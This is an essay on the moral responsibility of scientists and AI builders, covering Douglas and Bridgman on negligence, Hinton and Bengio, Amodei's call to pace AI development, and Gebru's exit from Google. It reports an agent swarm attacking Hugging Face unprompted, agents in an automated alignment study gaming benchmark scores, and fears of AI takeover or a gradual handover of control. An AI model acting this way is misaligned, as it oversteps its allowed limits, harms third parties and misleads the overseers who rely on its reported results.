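The comparison with Fuchs is unfair to a scientist who merely declines to pursue or publish something, since Fuchs broke the law and gave weapons secrets to a foreign state. Bronowski's point about elections is better, but it works best when an elected government has commissioned the research. No elected body decided what should happen to GPT-2 in 2019, so OpenAI had no public mandate either to release the full model or to hold it back. If builders are the only people in a position to decide, their lack of a mandate is a reason to give others a say, but they should still decide carefully in the meantime.

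### Duties of the job and duties of everyone

The philosopher Heather Douglas makes the main case on the other side in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003). She separates role responsibilities, which come with a position, from general responsibilities, which everyone has. A scientist's role responsibilities include reporting data honestly, sharing important results, answering valid criticism, reviewing colleagues' papers and training students. Taking on a role usually adds duties without removing any. Parents, for example, acquire special duties to their children and keep the duties they had before. Anyone who thinks scientists may ignore the consequences of their research therefore has to explain why being a scientist removes a general duty when being a parent does not.

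The relevant general duty is not to expose other people to unreasonable risk. Douglas follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg and ordinary legal usage in calling people who breach this duty reckless if they know they are creating an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they don't know but should. Some risks are reasonable, so speeding through a city may be justified to get a badly injured passenger to hospital, but not for fun.

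In her main example, a landowner burns off the brush on his field during a dry summer, and the fire spreads to the neighbours' land. He was negligent if he never thought about how to control the fire, and reckless if he knew it might escape and lit it anyway because he did not care. Either way, he is responsible for the damage even though he did not intend it.

A scientist who takes the same care weighs the good that a piece of knowledge could do against the harm, and considers what would happen if she has made a mistake. This is a much smaller duty than the one Bridgman rejected, which was to make sure that society uses discoveries well. No scientist could fulfil that duty. A landowner who clears a firebreak and keeps water at hand has done what he should, even if a freak wind then carries the fire over the hill. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, because scientists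 may be unable to guarantee good uses, as Bridgman argued, and still have a duty to take reasonable care, as Douglas argued.

### Why scientists are not like defence lawyers

Some roles do cancel a general duty. A defence lawyer does not have to report a past crime that a client reveals, although Douglas thinks most other people would have to. This exemption makes sense only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crimes, so the job still gets done when the lawyer keeps quiet.

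Koepsell (2009) writes in *On Genies and Bottles* that ethics committees examine experiments on human subjects, but no regulatory body had to examine research whose only danger was to future populations. In one of his examples, Australian scientists put a mouse gene into the mousepox virus and produced a strain that killed even vaccinated mice. The only subjects were mice, but anyone who read the results could see that a similar change might make smallpox deadly to vaccinated people.

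Scientists might still claim an exemption if knowledge mattered more than anything else. Douglas answers that controlled tests on human beings would be the best, and perhaps the only, way to fully understand what chemicals do to the body, yet people would not hand over their children for such tests. Since people refuse to do some things even to gain knowledge, they have to weigh it against other things they value.

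This refutes the literal version of Bridgman's claim but not the moderate one. Forbidding experiments on children hinders science much less than requiring every scientist to think through every use of every result would. Douglas admits that more reflection may slow science down, just as careful driving makes a journey longer, and she writes that "such is the price we all pay for responsible behavior". She does not estimate how much slower science would be. But the slowdown should be modest if the duty is reasonable care, because reasonable care does not include precautions more burdensome than the risk warrants.

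Society could also try to exempt scientists by appointing other people to worry about the consequences. Douglas thinks this would fail, because scientists make important choices during their research, when they adjust a method, classify data or interpret a result. The published report may not show that there was a choice. For example, someone who builds a face recognition program has to decide how alike two faces must be before the program reports a match. A low threshold will lead to more false accusations, and a high one will let more guilty people go unrecognised. A politician who later reads that the program is 97% accurate cannot tell from that figure how, or whether, the builder weighed one mistake against the other.

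Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb worried that the first test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and concluded that this could not happen. Douglas suggests that only scientists immersed in the project could have foreseen the danger and ruled it out.

Outsiders could take over the duty completely only if they followed every project from beginning to end and had the power to change the scientists' decisions. Review boards for human subjects have that power at only one stage. Douglas also considers a compromise in which scientists think about consequences only when they design a study. She rejects it because studies rarely go as planned and scientists have to make new judgements along the way.

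She argues that scientists therefore have to choose between bearing the duty themselves and giving up much of their freedom to direct their own research. They can share the duty with ethics boards, and public discussion can help when a research programme is planned in advance, but the more of the duty they hand over, the more control they lose.

The argument fits a professor better than an employee of a frontier lab. The employee has already given much of her autonomy to the company, but the company does not necessarily take over her duty to think about consequences in return. The argument fits the company well, because it controls its research. To be rid of the duty, it would have to give outsiders the power to overrule it.

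### A defence of Bridgman

Jalloh thinks Bridgman's position survives this criticism. On Jalloh's reading, Bridgman saw science as something an individual pursues to understand the world, and he thought only values that serve understanding could count within it. Jalloh compares it to chess. A player might choose a weaker move to teach his opponent something, but this does not justify the move as chess.

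The comparison with chess is right about what can justify a scientific conclusion. A theory does not become truer because society would be better off if it were true. But a chess player also has duties that don't come from the rules of chess, such as calling an ambulance if his opponent collapses. Jalloh accepts that scientists can have responsibilities of this sort, and insists only that they lie outside science proper.

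He also objects that being best placed to prevent a harm does not give someone a special duty tied to a role. A passer-by who is the only person near a drowning child must save the child because anyone in that position would have to, and being closest is not a role. This is true, but it hardly weakens the 2003 argument, which relies on a duty that scientists share with everyone else, to avoid recklessness and negligence.

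In practice, Bridgman did consider consequences. During the war, he had measured how uranium and plutonium behave under high pressure, and this kind of work contributed to the design of bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. In March 1946 he wrote to Bethe about the nuclear tests planned for Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. He worried that there might be a weakness in the argument that the ocean could not explode. If the public later learned that scientists had taken such a chance without doing everything in their power to guard against it, he wrote, the reaction might end scientific freedom. He found this more worrying than the explosion itself, which "would not very much affect a world of dead men".

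Bridgman's reason was the survival of science, but he asked scientists for the same care that Douglas does and expected the same penalty if they neglected it. Their remaining disagreement is over whether society may insist on that care. Jalloh presents Bridgman as welcoming responsibility that scientists accept voluntarily and resisting any that others impose. Douglas has the better argument here, because society insists that drivers and landowners take care, and few people think this has destroyed their freedom.

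### How much must a reasonable scientist foresee?

Whether someone was negligent depends on what she should have known, and the usual test is what a reasonable person would have done in the same circumstances. Douglas thinks this test may be easier to apply to scientists than to other people. Scientists belong to close communities and constantly discuss the implications of their work, especially when arguing that it is relevant, so an investigator can find out what a scientist's colleagues were saying about a risk before she took it.

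But this makes the standard depend on the habits of the field. If everyone in a field neglects a danger, its journals will contain no discussion of it, and everyone will look reasonable. AI may have been such a field for a long time. In 2009 a panel of its leading researchers was sceptical about any large-scale loss of control. Yet if all the landowners in a dry valley burned their brush without a firebreak, most people would blame every one of them. The test must also include what a scientist could have learned from outsiders and dissenters. She cannot investigate every alarming letter, but a warning in *Science* from a mathematician of Wiener's standing deserved at least a few hours' thought.

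It also matters how much detail a scientist must be able to foresee to count as negligent. If it is enough to know that someone might misuse her work, nearly every scientist knows this already, and it doesn't tell her what to do. Almost nobody would count as negligent if the standard required foreseeing the product and the victim. A workable test is whether she could have foreseen enough to act differently, such as by running another check, delaying a release, warning somebody or choosing another problem. How often researchers can foresee that much is an empirical question.

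On this test, scientists doing basic research also have the duty, but they often need to do very little to meet it. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio needed to do almost nothing in 2014, because it is hard to think of a precaution that would have made sense. But the duty applies to each new decision, and all three could foresee much more by 2020, when GPT-3 had shown what large networks of this kind could do.

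Koepsell raises a harder case, in which a scientist thinks of a way to double the yield of a hydrogen bomb. Unlike researchers on nuclear fission, this scientist cannot point to any peaceful uses, and Koepsell asks whether he has a duty not to pursue the idea. Douglas allows that the risks of some research might justify forbidding it. She thinks such cases are very rare, because nobody can be sure what a research programme will discover and there are usually other ways to reduce the harm.

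### Were Hinton and Bengio negligent?

Hinton denies doing anything he knew to be wrong, so the charge to examine is negligence. Feinberg lists several forms of negligence. Hinton's regret that he didn't consider safety earlier suggests one of them, a failure to attend to "the very possibility that harmful consequences might ensue".

But a person who fails to think about a risk is negligent only if the risk they created was unreasonable. For most of Hinton's career, neural networks could do very little, so even if he had considered Wiener's warning in 1986, he could reasonably have continued his work. It is harder to say this of the ten years after Google bought his company in 2013. By then the networks worked, and Stuart Russell was asking the field what would happen if it succeeded. Hinton believed general-purpose AI was decades away, but safety still mattered because research on it might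 take just as long. There is a case that he was negligent in those years, though a mild one, since many of his colleagues thought as he did and it isn't clear that the risk would be smaller today if he had acted differently.

The case against Bengio is strongest for the years 2019 to 2022. After reading Russell's book about losing control of AI, he kept trying to give neural networks deliberate reasoning, which would have made them more capable and brought the danger closer. Feinberg's list also includes hasty scrutiny and wilful blindness to the size of a risk. Bengio's own explanation, that researchers reach for reassuring arguments, comes close to describing wilful blindness. In his defence, he thought human-level AI was far off, and he supported some precautions. He was probably not reckless, because he did not yet believe the risk was as large as he now thinks it was.

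Both men were recalling their earlier selves after ChatGPT had made the danger look much more obvious, which is a reason to discount their self-criticism a little. People who share their fears and are building more capable systems now cannot say that they never thought of the danger. They are reckless if the risk they are taking is unreasonable, so their defence has to be that the risk is justified.

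### The promises in machine learning papers

Researchers often say they cannot predict how others will use their work, but many still predict that it will do good. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025), in *Dead Zone of Accountability*, examine this habit in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. They use the term "social claims" for statements that a method will benefit people or be useful in practice. Papers in the field often make such claims, usually with no evidence beyond a score on a standard set of test data. One paper, for example, described face recognition as "convenient and non-intrusive". Kou and colleagues contrast such claims with the case of Robert Williams, an innocent man whom police arrested because of a face recognition error. They do not trace his arrest to any particular paper, and they leave the causal links between claims and harms to future work.

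Kou and colleagues use the term "dead zone of accountability" for the parts of a field, such as its methods, measures of success and institutional habits, that resist criticism and meaningful accountability. One excuse for avoiding this accountability is that judging social effects is not part of a machine learning researcher's role. Kou and colleagues reply that they are not asking anyone to become a social scientist, and that there is a middle ground between doing everything and doing nothing. They also deny that outside pressure must harm free inquiry. In the 1980s, for example, AIDS activists objected that researchers were testing drugs on groups of patients who were too much alike. Scientists ended up with two valid ways of designing a trial, one of them closer to ordinary medical practice.

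Kou and colleagues think researchers would change little by deleting their social claims, because reviewers and funders would still assume that the work was useful. They also reject the argument that the matter is too difficult and should be left to the people who build products. Even if nobody knows how a claim in a paper leads to harm, they say, that does not excuse researchers from trying to find out.

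They blame the field's way of working as much as its beliefs. Researchers typically compete at the same tasks, on the same public data and for the same kind of score, which pushes practical and social goals aside. They cite a complaint by John McCarthy, who had been hostile to Weizenbaum's criticisms of AI. McCarthy compared the field's work on computer chess to geneticists concentrating on breeding fruit flies to race, which would produce some science but mainly very fast fruit flies.

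They propose treating a social claim like any other scientific claim, so that researchers have to state it clearly and defend it with evidence. Specialists in how people use computers would collect examples of such claims and the kinds of evidence that support them. The specialists would also help researchers draw diagrams that connect each claim to its evidence.

This proposal makes Oppenheimer's argument about unpredictable uses harder to rely on. A researcher who tells a funder that her method will help doctors has already predicted a use for it. She can fairly reply that misuse is harder to predict than the use she has in mind, but not that predicting uses is impossible. Bridgman had reason to support the proposal too, because he thought a commitment to understanding the world brought with it a commitment to honesty, and promising benefits without evidence is not very honest. Even people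 who think scientists have only the duties of their role therefore have a good reason to accept the proposal.

However, it would do little about the dangers that worry Hinton and Bengio. It would have required nothing more from the 2014 paper on attention, which promised better translations and reported measurements of them. It deals mainly with technology that fails to do what researchers promised, whereas Hinton and Bengio fear technology that works. Kou and colleagues think that critics who concentrate on systems that work too well overlook how often real systems fail at basic tasks. AI has improved a great deal since they wrote, but a high score on a test still does not show that a program is safe to use in a police station.

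### Freedom with conditions

In *The Dark Side of Science*, a short opinion piece, Douglas dismisses as "sophistry" the idea that researchers are not responsible for how society uses science. Official opinion has been moving toward her view. In *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, Douglas (2021) reports that recent statements of scientists' responsibilities expect them to benefit humanity, as well as to communicate their results and treat their experimental subjects ethically. Most people in the second half of the 20th century saw social responsibility as opposed to scientific freedom, but in the newer statements the freedom to do research comes with responsibility for its effects on society.

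Statements of principle are easier to change than institutions, and Douglas adds that much of the system for overseeing research dates from the time of the older view. A committee set up to protect the volunteers in an experiment may do that job well without ever considering how a new language model could harm everyone else.

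## The case for builders leading on safety

If research committees do not ask what a new model could do to the public, the people building it may be the only ones who can. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is Best Left to Researchers*, a 2019 essay about OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2, similarly argued that researchers must make such decisions because policymakers move too slowly and understand too little of the technology. It expressed the hope that such restrictions would make researchers face what their work might do.

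That argument makes builders a stopgap until governments catch up. Other people think builders should lead even if governments become quick and well informed.

### Safety as part of engineering

Stuart Russell has often compared AI with civil engineering. Engineers don't treat bridges that stay up as a special branch of bridge-building, he points out, because a bridge that falls down is simply a bad bridge. By the same reasoning, an AI system that does not reliably do what people want is badly made, and the people who design it have to fix it. In *Human Compatible*, which Bengio read in 2019, Russell proposes designing machines to be uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to ask first and to let people switch them off. Designers would need to build in this uncertainty, because an inspector could hardly add it to a finished machine.

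Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, prefers a comparison with jet engines. Engineers made these extremely reliable by refining real engines over decades, without first needing a general theory of safe flight. LeCun has said that it would have made little sense in 1925 to worry about controlling airliners carrying hundreds of people at near the speed of sound.

Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun both think safety belongs in the design, but they disagree about the present danger. Russell thinks nobody can yet calculate whether highly capable AI is safe, as an engineer calculates a bridge's load before anyone drives across, and that companies are wrong to press ahead without doing so. LeCun thinks that the machines people fear do not exist, that today's language models will not turn into them, and that engineers will make such machines safe as they learn to build them.

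LeCun also distrusts the motives behind some of the warnings. tportal's *Amodei proziva Big Tech, LeCun optužuje za manipulaciju* reports that in November 2025 he accused Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, of manipulating lawmakers into restricting open models, which anyone can download. He told a worried senator that the senator was being misled by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. LeCun was then about to leave his post as chief AI scientist at Meta, which also had a stake in the matter because it had released open models.

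LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which became reliable partly because each failure did limited damage and engineers could study it to improve the next engine. His optimism depends on AI failing in the same limited way, and on there being time to learn from the failures. The events of 2026 count against him on time. That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. LeCun may still be right that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, but these agents, which were already in use, attacked a real company without it.

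The engineering comparisons are a good reason for builders to do much of the safety work, but neither shows that they should decide what counts as safe enough or judge their own work. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will carry a given load, but not whether the town needs it or whose houses should make way for it. Bridge builders must also follow codes whether or not they agree with them, and aviation authorities must certify a jet engine before it carries passengers. Knowing how to build a system doesn't mean knowing what its consequences will be, as Weizenbaum learned from ELIZA's users. Even the 2019 essay called for researchers to work with people who understand the social effects.

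### Knowledge and access to the models

Builders also have the models themselves, which outsiders usually lack. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses this to explain why he now wants to slow AI down but saw little point in the pause that Bengio and others called for in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like learning about human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls current models a gold mine of insight into what can go wrong.

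Amodei has a point about deception, since researchers can't test a remedy for it on a model that doesn't deceive. But he overstates it. He was working on AI's risks himself in 2016, when the models were much weaker still, and he presumably thought that work was useful.

A study from August 2026 gives a better idea of what access is worth. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some alignment research by themselves. The work came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. They tried to correct ten failures:

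- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- violations of privacy
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
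- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the published research, proposed a training method and wrote it up. If a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program then scored the result on several benchmarks, or standard tests. The score for each benchmark $b$ was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

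$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that scored 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards had closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks. That mean falls to zero if a method brings no improvement on just one benchmark, so the agents could not succeed by doing very well on one and ignoring the rest.

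For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports in its summary that they closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six human researchers averaged 20%. That comparison overstates the agents' lead because it sets their best methods against the typical human one. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal on deception at only 20%.

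Chen and colleagues warn against treating the result as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Scores vary by chance, so the highest of 150 is probably partly luck. The study concludes that humans should choose or build the tests, agents should search for promising methods, and humans should then refine what the agents find.

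A university could have done most of this work without special access to models. The agents were correcting small open models from Alibaba, Microsoft, Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, which anyone can download. The study's code is public, and running an agent cost about $4 an hour. Only one part clearly needed an insider. In that trial, a weaker Claude model trained an early version of Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training and which outsiders could get only from Anthropic. This closed 65% of the gap within 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

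An AI company could give outsiders the access its employees have, though. Amodei wants every frontier lab to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", which would make little sense if he thought only employees could use it. Once outsiders have that access, the builders' remaining advantage is practical skill. The people who train a model every day know its quirks and can change its training the same afternoon, whereas an evaluator who finds a fault still has to persuade someone to fix it. This gives builders a large part in safety research, but no special claim to decide which failures matter.

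That choice becomes more important as agents do more of the research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such research could contain systematic errors that both the agents and their human supervisors miss, leaving a company wrongly confident that its next model is aligned. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by picking failures that existing benchmarks measure. Even so, their monitors caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Agents that are good at improving benchmark scores also won't fix failures that no benchmark measures.

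### Taking part in the race

Amodei left OpenAI because he disagreed with its approach to safety, and he co-founded Anthropic in 2021. The company has since had to explain why people who fear AI should build it. Amodei answers that refusing would either deprive people of great benefits or place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape its rules and norms.

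Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from November, that many organisations can build powerful AI and that the danger depends heavily on how they do it. A careful company can therefore reduce the risk from other companies' models as well as its own by starting what he calls a "race to the top". Rivals can adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they have to match its good practices if they want the same staff. Amodei says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

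This goes further than Hinton's excuse that somebody else would have done the work. Amodei believes that the world is safer because Anthropic in particular is doing it. He therefore needs evidence that rivals have become more careful, and by enough to outweigh any harm from Anthropic's presence. His story about recruits is some evidence that they have become more careful, though it comes from the head of the company and shows interest more than action. He also says that Anthropic's record "validates the overall strategy", but outsiders would have to check that judgement against the commitments the company has kept and broken.

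Each company that joins the race does harm by giving the others a reason to hurry, and a strong company gives them more reason than a weak one. Amodei admits this, writing that the race to the top works better from the front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is inducing its rivals to run two races at once, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also points to Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep part of the benefit.

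Other critics dispute that powerful AI is coming anyway. Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory, calls it lazy thinking to treat superintelligence as inevitable and its safety as the only problem left to solve. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he does not say whether Meta's work is part of the "default path" he wants the industry to leave. His criticism is still sound. Powerful AI looks inevitable to each company partly because the others are building it, and the others justify their work the same way.

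### Amodei's call to slow down

By September 2026, Amodei had decided that careful building was no longer enough. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

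Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to align their models and outsiders to confirm that they had done so, but he did not propose that companies stop training models.

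OpenAI had been moving in the same direction. A few days earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, now said he agreed with Amodei that "we need to pace the frontier" and that this had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

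Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. That charge had some basis, since Amodei's plan includes keeping advanced chips from China.

Altman's promise is probably the best single piece of evidence for the race to the top, because Anthropic's main rival matched a demanding commitment almost as soon as Anthropic made it. Yet the essay also supports the critics. Amodei lists his own company among those where AI is speeding up AI research, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code in September. Anthropic had joined the race to make it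 safer, but by then it was helping to set a pace that its chief executive thought dangerous. Jacob Coxon had just resigned from the company over such fears. Amodei still considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", but in November he called for laws that would set speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

### Does the plan hand power to AI?

Even if careful builders win the race, they still have to decide how to use what they have built. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described one possible outcome in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his personal views. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. Human managers only slow the company down, so they have a strong incentive to hand over decisions to the AI systems. If this happens throughout the economy, people lose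 control of it without anyone deciding that they should. Ball thinks many people in the industry quietly expect something like this.

On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some of Anthropic's employees expected such a handover and thought it would often be right. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with discussions inside the company. She also cited an old company slide, made public in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei had said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. The reasoning resembles the argument that insisting on a human driver starts to look unethical if self-driving cars demonstrably save more lives. But Mills also quoted him as saying that in many cases people should stay in charge even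 if they make worse decisions.

Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy, but that even if they were right, efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He thinks this objection applies "word for word" to government by AI.

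He distinguished governing the world from doing particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said his views on automating tasks were mixed and no different from those of other AI companies. He did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision. He also urged caution about using AI for alignment research, because people may not be able to trust its work. He accused some of his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning, saying they repeated slogans about human control without changing their products.

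The Straits Times remarks that Amodei did not address his earlier statements, which is a little unfair. He defended one about autonomous weapons but said nothing specific about the one on life-critical decisions, though his distinction between tasks and government probably covers it. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, concludes in *Being Against Handoverism* that the reply matches what Amodei has always said in public. On the available evidence, the charge that Amodei wants AI to rule is wrong, though it is harder to know what his employees think.

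Ball's scenario remains a problem for Amodei, because nobody in it wants AI to rule either. People hand over one task after another, each time for a good reason, until AI is allocating capital and running companies. We cannot infer from Amodei's sincerity where he would stop handing over tasks. Mowshowitz thinks that most AI companies know a handover would be deeply unwelcome but have no better plan, so they talk about democracy and hope that a solution will emerge. He knows of only one alternative that would be less bad, which is not to build superintelligent AI. The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful that people could stay in control by using AI systems to monitor other AI systems, but he too thinks the industry will fail at this on its current path.

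Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* makes a more basic objection. If AI will change the world as much as Amodei believes, a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build it, and he has already made that decision for everyone else. Amodei can reply that other companies would have gone ahead, but that explains why Anthropic takes part without giving it a mandate. He seems uneasy about this too. In September he told CBS that he might accept some form of joint oversight by democratic governments, but thought it would take years to arrange. In an interview the year before, he said that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions and, when asked, that nobody had elected him and Altman.

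## The case for outside experts and the public setting the agenda

The open letter that Bengio signed in March 2023 objected to a few companies making decisions about AI, long before Amodei said he was uneasy about this. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) quotes the letter as asking whether people should develop minds that might one day outsmart and replace them, and answering that "such decisions must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Some of the letter's fiercest critics agreed with that statement but with little else in the letter.

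People who want to take the agenda away from builders give four reasons. First, builders have a stake in the answer. Second, training a model doesn't teach anyone how hospitals, labour markets or wars work. Third, builders' choice of risks can push aside harms that are already happening. Fourth, people who bear a risk should have a say in it, however much the builders know. These reasons support different alternatives. The second is a reason to consult doctors or economists, while the fourth is a reason to give patients and workers a say even if they know nothing about AI.

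### The paper Google did not want

The best-known dispute over builders' stake in how AI's risks are judged is about Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020. Gebru, an engineer, co-led an AI ethics team there with Margaret Mitchell. That autumn, she and Mitchell wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about large language models, with the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues. The title compares such a model to a parrot, which repeats phrases without knowing what they imply. The paper gathered earlier findings on the energy used in training and on the biases hidden in collections of text too large for anyone to check. It contained no new experiments, Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*.

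In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove her name and her team's names from it. Gebru's manager was instructed to read her a document listing the objections but not to send it. By her account, it contained complaints that the paper was too bleak but no specific suggestions for changing it. She offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team could cope without her. She also emailed a list of women at Google's main AI laboratory and accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices". Kacholia rejected the offer, criticised the second email and ended Gebru's employment at once. Gebru says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

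Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, said that the paper was not good enough, partly because one section left out newer work on saving energy. He also said that the team had not followed the approval process. Many AI researchers found the objection about missing work odd, since people normally fix a missing citation by adding it. A conference accepted the paper anyway. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too and accused her of taking confidential documents. According to Simonite's sources, she had been collecting her notes on alleged discrimination. That May, Google announced that language models would be more central to its search engine.

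Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper, or why. Gebru had already clashed with managers over diversity, and their complaint about her second email had nothing to do with language models. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what Google's executives thought about the risks. It is better evidence that executives control research inside a company, because they could block a fairly mild paper on an important product without telling the researchers whose objections had led to the decision. Deborah Raji, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, concluded that "true accountability needs to come from the outside". Still, insiders can change what a company does when their employer allows it. The same team had earlier helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service when Microsoft and Amazon were selling theirs for almost any purpose.

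Someone's stake in a question is a good reason not to let them judge it, but we can't infer from it which way they are wrong. Critics accuse AI companies both of hiding harms and of exaggerating how powerful their products are. Either could help sales, so we can't use self-interest to decide whether to believe a company's reassurances or its warnings. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) reports that warnings fill 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus for investors, and that one of them concerns a threat to humanity's existence. A cynic may attribute that warning to lawyers or advertising, but would still need other evidence to find out whether it is true.

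### What training a model does not teach

The American company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the program could score well in tests by repeating what a doctor had already worked out. A good engineer might have noticed this mistake, but so might anyone with even brief experience of a hospital ward.

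In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They argue that it does most of its good and harm when organisations put it to use, which takes decades. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged their buildings and their workers' jobs around them. If AI is similar, many of the important questions about its safety concern organisations and laws. For instance, whether a chatbot helps a terrorist make a biological weapon depends partly on whether he can buy the materials and has the practical skill. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that researchers have concentrated on what models could do and know little about how attackers use them. The institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* likewise holds that the expertise needed to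 reduce harm "often lies outside the companies that develop AI models".

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, made a related case in *Science* in July 2023. Their article, "AI safety on whose terms?", argued against a narrowly technical approach. Lazar says in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they wanted more "sociotechnical" work, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Albergotti (2024) quotes their warning in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that people use unchecked digital technologies "to pursue power and profit" at the expense of human rights and democracy.

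Alignment research has a gap, because the developers or users of an aligned system may want something that is bad for everyone else. An employer, for example, could use a perfectly aligned system to spy on its staff. Making the system more obedient would only make the spying more efficient, so someone also has to ask who gives the system its instructions.

Lazar still wants builders involved. In November 2023 he helped run a workshop at Stanford for AI safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. He thinks the best hope for setting goals such as safety is to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of society (Stanford HAI, 2024). That is a good reason to share the agenda but not to hand it over, because a sociologist who has never tested a model may misjudge what it can do, just as an engineer may misjudge how a hospital works.

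### Which harms come first

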